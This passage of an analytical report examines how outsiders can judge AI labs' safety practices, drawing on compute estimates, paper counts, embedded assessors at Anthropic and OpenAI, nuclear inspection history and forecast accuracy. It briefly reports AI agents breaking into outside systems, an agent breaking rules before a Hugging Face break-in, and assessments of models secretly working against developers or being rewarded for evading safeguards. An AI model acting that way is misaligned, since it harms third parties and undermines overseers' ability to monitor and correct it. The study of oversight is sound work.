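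Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a site in Nebraska with a power capacity of 237 megawatts in September 2026 and computing capacity equal to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A power estimate based on cooling equipment alone could be off by a factor of two, which would put the site anywhere between about 120 and 470 megawatts. Epoch also used regulatory filings, so the uncertainty is probably smaller. It expects the site's power to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028 and its computing capacity to grow 4.5-fold, which requires newer chips that do much more computing per watt. To estimate computing capacity from power, an analyst therefore has to know which chips are inside, and a photograph of the roof doesn't show them. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative.

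Chinese labs are harder to measure this way because they do much of their largest-scale training abroad, so a count of data centres in China would miss the chips they use elsewhere. People in the industry told a contributor to the Asia Society report on the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai that they still relied largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they accessed through offshore partners. Moonshot has allegedly used such chips in South-East Asia.

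Even a perfect estimate of a lab's computing power would indicate its capability, not how much safety testing it does. Outside observers could see that the N1 moon rocket had no test stand, but AI testing needs no separate facility because a lab can test a model on the same chips that trained it. Thermal images can't distinguish a lab that uses a tenth of its computing power for safety tests from an otherwise identical lab that uses none, because both give off the same amount of heat.

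### What chip purchases show

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory follows Chinese technology news. Its *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a June report by the Chinese site Leiphone. Leiphone found that big Chinese companies were increasingly buying Nvidia's B300 chips directly instead of through middlemen, although the chips are under American export controls.

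Purchases like these, or a proven case of smuggling, help an observer estimate how large a model a company could train. Smuggling should barely change the observer's estimate of how careful the company is, though. The American rule is meant to slow China down, not to prevent accidents, and a careful Chinese lab that is short of chips has as much reason to evade it as a careless one.

Chips might affect safety indirectly. Several people at the Shanghai conference argued that labs short of computing power are more likely to test inadequately. This is plausible, but the same people also wanted Washington to relax its controls, and a lab with more chips could use all of them to train a larger model.

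### Counting safety papers

Research output is a little more closely related to safety practice, since a lab needs people who understand the risks. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation and 6,772 with one at a Chinese organisation. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. About 14% of each country's articles were among the most cited in the field, so the Chinese articles were not noticeably less influential.

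These figures depend on a very broad definition of safety. An earlier ETO analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, explains that a machine-learning model picks out articles on a wide range of safety and security topics, sometimes wrongly. Papers published only in Chinese are left out. The analysis credited American organisations with 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 13,500. The newer American count is lower even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, by which time American output had grown. The method or the data on authors must have changed, so the fall in the American share from 30% to 21% does not show a loss of interest in safety.

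The figures for companies are even less useful. IBM had 241 articles, Tencent 162 and Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, 93. Baidu came tenth with 76, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did not make the list. Bosch's higher ranking does not show that it handles advanced AI more carefully than Anthropic does.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, uses a narrower definition and counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced models. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives an early figure, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports newer figures from the July 2026 edition.

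| Source of the count | Period | Chinese safety papers a month |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, broad definition | 2019–2024 | 94 on average |
| Concordia AI, advanced models only | Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 on average |
| Concordia AI, advanced models only | June 2025 | About 36 |
| Concordia AI, advanced models only | April 2026 | 57 |

The growth is probably real, although the last two figures are for single months and papers tend to bunch around conference deadlines. But 20 of the 28 main research groups that Concordia identified are at universities, so the count is mainly evidence about academic research, which companies would still have to apply. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in Concordia's own model tests, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

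### Departments and job titles

Information about a company's own safety staff would be more relevant if outsiders could tell what those staff do. In August 2026 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly created an "AI data and safety" department that ranks alongside Seed, which develops its models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw livestreaming and platform responsibility at TikTok. Clean data can make a model safer, but none of the reported tasks involves testing for dangerous abilities or monitoring agents, so the department's high rank may be less encouraging than it looks.

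Job advertisements are open to the same misreading, and translation makes it worse. The Chinese word *anquan*, like its Russian counterpart, means both safety and security. A company that advertises for *anquan* staff may want people to remove forbidden content, defend its network or test its models, so an observer has to read the listed duties instead of counting how often the word appears. An advertisement also shows only that there is a vacancy, which can mean that a team is growing or that people keep leaving it.

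A safety team's authority matters more than its size. A dozen people who can stop a release may protect the public better than a hundred who can only write reports, but an organisation chart rarely shows who can overrule whom. The survey in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. This is a sensible way to learn about a team's authority, though four of the nine companies did not reply.

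### Speeches at home and abroad

Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI "must be kept under human control". Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control he meant. Earlier that month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had listed six kinds of AI risk in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine. He began with hostile forces using faked videos and automated accounts to stir up unrest, and his remedies included stronger Party leadership but not slower development. Lee concludes that Chinese leaders worry most about the Party losing control of information and society, although official policy also recognises the danger of AI escaping human control.

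Statements to a domestic audience deserve more weight than statements to a foreign one because officials and companies at home may have to act on them. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The summary is better evidence of the leadership's priorities than a line in a summit speech, but it is only indirect evidence of what engineers at DeepSeek do.

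Company leaders are closer to the work. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, recently said AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation on safety. This suggests that he knows about the risk. But the statement was easy to make, and calling for international cooperation does not commit Z.ai to anything.

### What fieldwork adds

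*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to study the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association was launched in Paris in February 2025, and little had been published about it before this study.

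Small public details suggested to the researchers that the association existed mainly to talk to foreigners. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University, it had no visible staff or budget of its own, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name put "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reversed the order. An observer should therefore not assume that the association tests Chinese models, as its British and American counterparts do, although some of its member institutions run their own tests.

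The main text rarely separates what people said in interviews from what the documents contained. But some of its findings, such as the rumours that circulated in late 2024 and the debate over who would lead the new body, would have been hard to get from official documents. Several groups appeared to be bidding for the role, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The researchers also judged that the association's experts seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government's support probably had more to do with wanting a seat in international talks, a difference in motives that founding documents seldom record.

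Even so, the interviews did not show how the association was connected to the government. Singer and colleagues suggested that its sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful planning agency. That October they wrote in AI Frontiers that a commission official had publicly confirmed that the association had government backing. This is consistent with the commission being the sponsor but does not prove it.

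Interviews can also reveal unpublished tests. According to Lee, a source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek evaluated its models for severe risks and kept the results private. If that is right, observers who took DeepSeek's silence to mean it did no testing were wrong. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, which makes the claim more believable.

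People inside labs do not always know what their government is planning. In July 2026, lab leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no official pressure to stop releasing model weights. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to advanced models. The Asia Society's contributor suggested that the labs had not been told, that officials disagreed, or that the planned limits were narrower than a general ban on open weights. By late October, China had new AI export controls, which Concordia's newsletter described as "not the end of open weight". This supports the last explanation, though the labs may also not have been told.

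One contributor to a report came away from Shanghai with the impression that labs had little interest in loss of control, while another, Paul Triolo, saw a maturing network of institutions that evaluate models. Both can be right, because they were mostly describing different organisations. Triolo also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most technically capable of the evaluators, could require companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba to hand over a model before release.

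### Does national character predict a careless lab?

Bill Drexel, an American security analyst, and colleagues have argued that China's record of industrial accidents and its public's optimism about technology make careless AI development there more likely. They assume that habits from mines and chemical plants carry over to AI labs, and that an enthusiastic public puts little pressure on companies to be careful. The US Office of Technology Assessment's similar 1981 remark about Soviet officials' faith in technology did not identify the dangerous reactors.

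A country's record can reasonably affect the base rate if its factories resemble its AI labs closely enough, but evidence about a particular lab should count for much more. Suppose an observer thinks 40% of Chinese labs and 30% of American ones are careless (invented figures). Documents then leak from one lab in each country, and a careless lab is 12 times as likely as a careful one to produce such documents. The estimates for the two labs rise to 89% and 84%, so the leaks change them far more than nationality does.

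Labs in the same country also differ a great deal. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, the four wholly American companies averaged 1.73 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point that partly reflects how much each company discloses. Anthropic and xAI, both American, were two points apart. The AI agents known to have broken into outside systems in 2026 came mostly from American developers, which is not what we would expect if Chinese labs were more careless, although Chinese labs may have had less capable models or reported less.

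The evidence from 2025 gave more support to Drexel's view. By October, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, though companies elsewhere also had a mixed record. In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) described Chinese labs as acknowledging tests for dangerous capabilities without systematically adopting them.

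A year later, Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with independent tests of severe risks, according to Thorbecke the first from a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. National character does not change in a year, so it cannot explain these changes. More capable models, new official guidance and fear of foreign restrictions are more plausible explanations, but they would have different consequences. For example, a company that acts mainly to avoid foreign restrictions may stop once the threat has passed.

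Critics of the cultural argument are also right that Chinese regulation has moved towards safety, though not very far. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a standards body has issued guidelines for AI emergencies. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted that those guidelines mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The government also wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 90% by 2030, which gives local officials a reason to hurry.

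Public optimism about AI is a poor predictor of how people react to a specific danger. In March 2026, China's security ministry published a guide to the risks of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, under the title "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The topic drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to AI Safety in China.

Weak incident reporting isn't unique to China either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by Yi Zeng in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The results are not meant to rank countries, and the study did not assess individual labs.

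### How Chinese analysts read American labs

Chinese analysts often rely on American measurements. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote that major developers were disclosing less about their training data and model sizes. They cited a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their main source was the *2026 AI Index Report*, also from Stanford, so their commentary does not independently confirm the trend.

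When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". American companies have commercial reasons to want their rivals to slow down, but those motives don't show how carefully the companies test their own models.

Officials in Washington set American chip export controls, so observers cannot learn from them whether OpenAI or Anthropic monitors its agents. At the Shanghai conference, several people inferred from the controls that Washington did not really care about safety, because otherwise it would let Chinese labs have more computing power for testing. That inference has the same weakness as judging a Chinese lab's habits by its government's speeches.

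Chinese analysts could study American labs more closely. American building permits and regulatory filings are often public, former employees speak to the press, and most job advertisements and research papers are in English, which many Chinese researchers read. Yet published Chinese fieldwork on American labs comparable to the study by Singer and colleagues is hard to find.

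## What outsiders learn when they are let in

Observers who are let in can question staff and read records, but the host usually decides which rooms they enter and whom they meet. Foreign experts have visited nuclear plants on these terms for decades, while AI developers began admitting assessors with staff-like access only in 2026.

### American visits to Soviet reactors

In February 1978 a team from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, went to the Soviet Union to discuss reactor safety. One commissioner had asked to hear anything the team learned about the reported explosion in the Urals. The team raised the subject several times and showed its hosts a New York Times article about it. According to the NRC, the officials always replied that they knew nothing about it, that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants, and that no such plant had ever had an incident of that kind.

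The officials may well not have known about the explosion, because it happened in the secret weapons programme. But they would have denied it even if they had known, so their denial was not evidence either way. According to a 1977 US government memo, earlier exchanges had included visits to stores of low-level waste but never to a reprocessing plant like Mayak, where the explosion happened.

The visitors learned more about reactors, and the US Office of Technology Assessment used some of what they learned in its 1981 chapter on Soviet nuclear power. But if the visitors had heard about the RBMK's flaws or the 1975 accident at Leningrad, the chapter did not report it.

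After Chernobyl, Soviet hosts were more forthcoming. In early 1987 Fred Bernthal of the NRC and nine other American officials spent two weeks in the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*. Three of them went to Chernobyl, where two reactors were running at full power again. The delegation learned that Soviet engineers were doing new studies of accident probabilities and planned to fit faster shutdown rods to similar reactors. Learning of the new rods was valuable because foreigners could tell from the plan that the Soviet side considered the slow rods a fault in the design and not just in one reactor.

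Bernthal, whose delegation had toured the Soviet Union's newest plants, also described the country's precautions as "consistent with that followed in much of the rest of the world now". His judgement may have been accurate for those plants, but it was a poor guide to the RBMKs and other older reactors that Western experts later considered well below international standards.

### The IAEA's invited missions

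The IAEA has made such visits routine. Since the early 1980s it has sent Operational Safety Review Teams to nuclear plants at the invitation of their governments. About a dozen specialists from several countries spend roughly three weeks watching work, interviewing staff and reading records, and compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards. They recommend improvements, and a smaller team usually returns within two years to check on progress. The teams do not grade plants and cannot close them. The IAEA releases each report after 90 days unless the host government objects.

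A related service, which reviews national regulators, sent a team to Japan in 2007, four years before the Fukushima accident. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers noticed this conflict of interest but concluded that the agency was independent in practice, and suggested only that the law could make its independence clearer. After the accident, a parliamentary inquiry found that regulators had given way to the plant's owner, TEPCO, and other power companies for years. In 2012 the government replaced the agency with a regulator outside the ministry.

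The reviewers were right to examine the regulator's independence, but they judged it too favourably. They could read the law in a few days, but an agency's independence shows mainly in its disputes with companies, and neither side has much reason to describe those to a visitor. Some of the worst evidence also did not exist when the reviewers visited in 2007. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, and the company gave the regulator that figure only four days before the 2011 tsunami.

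### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given "employee-like access" to staff of METR, the non-profit that also compares safety frameworks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see this material and publish their conclusions.

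Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with much the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

METR had started its first assessment before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. They did the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs and took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March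 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

METR learned more about Anthropic's safety posture by comparing the company's private risk report with the public version than from that estimate, which is about capability. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

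In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have known how close that judgment was.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, a wider right than the one it announced in October. It said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A foreign government can therefore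 use METR's conclusions, but it can't weigh most of the evidence itself.

A report without redactions does not necessarily come from a more open host. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three METR reviewers had based their work on a single internal document, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal.

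### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited subject to assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms of these assessments.

| Assessor | What it is to study | What it may use |
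|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six staff over four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained through rewards | Saved versions of the model, and training and monitoring records from that run |
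| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own software for analysing models |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The other three are closer to independent assessors, but their access varies. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like".

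OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research says that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still delay the publication of such findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September give it time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

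The rules on talking to staff may matter more. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the Nightingale group, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

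Von Arx's objection is serious. An assessor with a short list of approved contacts could easily have met the managers who handled the outage before the Hugging Face break-in, but not the team that had seen an agent break the rules. Reading internal messages might have helped the assessor connect the two.

These pilots had produced no findings by early December, when Transluce's six weeks were just beginning. Transluce has promised to publish what extra access it requests and whether OpenAI agrees. This would help foreign observers even if OpenAI redacted much of the report, because a refusal to show monitoring records would be a reason for concern.

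### What tests before release leave out

Outside testers have long had some access to unreleased models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British government institutes, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. Such tests can reveal a dangerous ability before customers get the model, but they don't evaluate the company itself.

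Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its expertise to labs and wants more access to them, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, a tester who received only the final model would have seen neither the leaky test environment nor the slow response to warnings.

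In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's staff could study all four companies over the same month, which an assessor embedded in one lab cannot do. That makes it easier to tell whether a weakness is unusual or common across the industry.

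Unless somebody leaks the answers, outsiders need access to find out:

- whether monitoring covers every place where staff run agents, or only some of them;
- what managers did about the alerts they received, including those that turned out to be harmless;
- whether the company's private estimates of risk match its public ones;
- whether an engineer can stop a training run without permission, and whether anyone has done so;
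- whether training has rewarded models for getting round safeguards.

Assessors who are given access may still not get an answer. They can settle some questions fairly well from technical records, but they have to rely more on interviews to learn whether engineers feel free to stop a run.

### When the host chooses the sample

Suppose a careless lab runs agents in ten places and fails to monitor them in two, while a careful lab monitors all ten. An assessor who picks three places at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one gap at the careless lab. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.47 and lowers the probability that the lab is careless from 30% to 17%. But if the lab picks the three places and knows where the gaps are, the assessor will find nothing at either lab, and the estimate stays at 30%. (These figures are invented.)

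Outside evidence can make up for some of the limits of a visit. The foreigners who toured Soviet biological institutes in 1991 saw through some of the cover stories because a defector had told them what to look for. An assessor at an AI lab could start from a victim's server logs or an employee's complaint and ask for the lab's records from the week in question.

Assessors may also be lenient with the lab that lets them in. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to refuse the audit.

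METR and Transluce refused payment, but outside evaluators can still depend on a lab for access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, and because the details are not yet settled, it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. However, it would also lose credibility if it seemed timid in its first report.

METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It contradicted Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. It also published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version, as METR (2026) explained in May. But the November finding was not especially hard for Anthropic to accept, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September that AI was speeding up AI development. A finding that Anthropic had ignored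 its own alarms would be a better test of METR's independence.

### Inspectors from a rival country

As of early December 2026, no foreign government body was publicly known to have access like METR's. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest, since it has tested unreleased American models and the monitoring systems that leading companies use internally. OpenAI has arguably let in a foreign assessor, because Apollo Research was founded in London, but Apollo does not work for a government.

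No evaluator of a Chinese lab was known to have such access either. Fangcun had access only to DeepSeek's public service. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of one model, but that does not amount to letting assessors watch how the company works.

A lab or its government may refuse a rival's inspectors without having anything to hide about safety. An inspector who learns enough to judge how a lab trains and monitors its models could also learn how to build better ones. Anthropic invited METR in but withheld METR's evidence from competitors, so it would hardly show more to a Chinese state institute. DeepSeek has the same reason to turn away CAISI, whose parent department also promotes American AI. Because careful and careless labs would both refuse, a refusal is almost no evidence of which kind a lab is.

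Trustworthy assessors can also lose secrets to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it in March. In May, attackers had also tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but a host has to consider the assessor's security as well as its own, especially if the assessor holds secrets from several competing labs.

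Asking narrower questions would reduce the risk. Before the Apollo-Soyuz flight, NASA's engineers needed to see only the parts of the Soviet space programme that could hurt their crew. An assessor whom both countries trusted could check whether a lab monitors all its internal agents, and tell the foreign government the answer without handing over the records. The foreign government would then need its own grounds for trusting the assessor, such as a say in who does the work and which records they sample. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

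## Whether ratings, promises and forecasts predicted outcomes

We can check the judgements of inspectors, graders and intelligence analysts against later events only if somebody recorded both the judgement and the result. Researchers have checked political forecasts, a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, and staff surveys at nuclear plants in this way. AI companies have a much shorter record.

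### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Some of the best evidence on intelligence forecasts comes from Canada, where analysts in one government unit gave numerical probabilities for most of their predictions. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. In one, the analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit determined whether each event had happened.

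The study measured calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If an analyst gives each of 50 events an 80% chance, about 40 should happen. If 48 happen, the analyst was underconfident, and if only 30 happen, the analyst was overconfident. Discrimination is the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. An analyst can be well calibrated without this ability. For example, if five in every 100 labs have a serious accident each year, an analyst who gives every lab a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a dangerous lab from a safe one.

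The Canadian analysts forecast well. They put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their probabilities were typically off by about 13 percentage points. Most of this error was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes removed almost two-thirds of it by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%. They chose the adjustment using the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

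*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) found the same pattern in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". But most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). An observer therefore can't assume that the CIA or its Chinese counterpart does as well as the Canadians.

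### Why rare accidents are harder

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) replied to the 2014 study in *Judging political judgment* and suggested that the questions had been fairly easy. The analysts were forecasting less than six months ahead in 59% of cases and less than a year ahead in 96%. Tetlock had earlier found that political experts forecast much less accurately, especially five years or more ahead.

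Serious accidents are also much rarer than the events in the Canadian study, which happened in about 40% or 60% of cases, judging by the variance that Mandel and Barnes report. Good scores are hard to interpret when events are rare, because they are easy to get. The usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the Canadian forecasters scored 0.074.

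Suppose that labs have ten serious accidents in 1,000 lab-years (a lab-year is one lab operating for one year). An analyst who always forecasts a 0% chance of an accident scores 0.010, far better than the Canadians, but misses every accident. Another analyst gives a 50% chance to 20 of the lab-years, including all ten with accidents, and 0% to the rest. The second analyst's forecasts are far more useful, but they score 0.005, only 0.005 better than the first analyst's.

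Tetlock and Mellers pointed out that the Brier score treats a false alarm and a missed warning as equally bad. An analyst could lead a forecasting contest with only one error, even if that error was failing to foresee a world war. They also noted that a clash that didn't happen may have come close to happening, so a forecaster who gave it a high probability was not necessarily wrong about the danger.

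"This lab is careless" is also more an explanation than a forecast. A quarter of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports were explanations, for instance of what had probably caused an event, and Mandel and Barnes did not score those. The Western verdicts on Kyshtym, Sverdlovsk and Wuhan were also explanations, and nobody can yet check whether the one on Wuhan was right.

### The Global Health Security Index

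The Global Health Security Index is a closer parallel to the grades that AI companies receive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19. They used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well each country could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5.

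*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared countries' Index scores with their reported Covid-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, with a correlation of +0.31 (on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relationship). The score no longer predicted deaths in either direction once the analysis allowed for other factors, such as the share of people over 65. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) studied the members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, and also concluded that the Index had failed to predict how they would respond.

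Reported deaths were a poor test, however, because better-prepared countries count their dead more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. At those rates, a high-income country with 1,000 deaths would report 750, while a sub-Saharan African country with 4,000 would report 360.

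Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems by calculating a ratio for each of 183 countries:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ_i (u_i × p_i)

Excess deaths are deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times, so counting them doesn't depend on doctors diagnosing COVID-19. In the denominator, u_i is the American COVID-19 death rate in age group i, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country. The sum of u_i × p_i over all age groups is the number of deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. The correlation between Index scores and excess death rates was +0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to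 have fewer deaths once the ages of their people were taken into account.

The relationship is moderate and accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. It also depends on the source of the data. The researchers could not reproduce their main result with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. They mainly used the 2021 edition of the Index, which its publishers had updated after the pandemic began. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

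The results also depended on when deaths were measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain went from +0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed the early results largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and the virus reaching developed countries sooner.

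But the Index did not always predict outcomes, even with better data. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) studied 177 countries, used death estimates from the same institute as Ledesma's team, and also adjusted for age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections per person or deaths per infection. Countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections.

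The 2023 study partly supports this. The Index's measure of government effectiveness correlated with the death ratio at −0.60, more strongly than the overall Index did, while its measure of biosafety correlated at only −0.24. The Index may therefore have predicted deaths mainly because well-governed countries score highly, rather than because its questions about laboratories and emergency plans covered the right precautions.

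In a later analysis, *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson used only scores from before the pandemic and separated 47 islands from 142 other countries and territories. Outside the islands, if one place had 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, another scoring ten points higher would be expected to have about 73. On the islands, scores were unrelated to excess deaths, which averaged 59 per 100,000 compared with 193 elsewhere. Many islands had kept the virus out by closing their borders, and Boyd and colleagues think the Index should give border closures more weight.

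In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) answer that such indices exist to show governments what they lack. A country needs laboratories and emergency plans, but its leaders still have to use them well. This is a reasonable defence of the Index as a checklist, but it doesn't help an outsider who wants to know which of two countries, or two AI labs, is more dangerous.

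### Safety-culture surveys at nuclear plants

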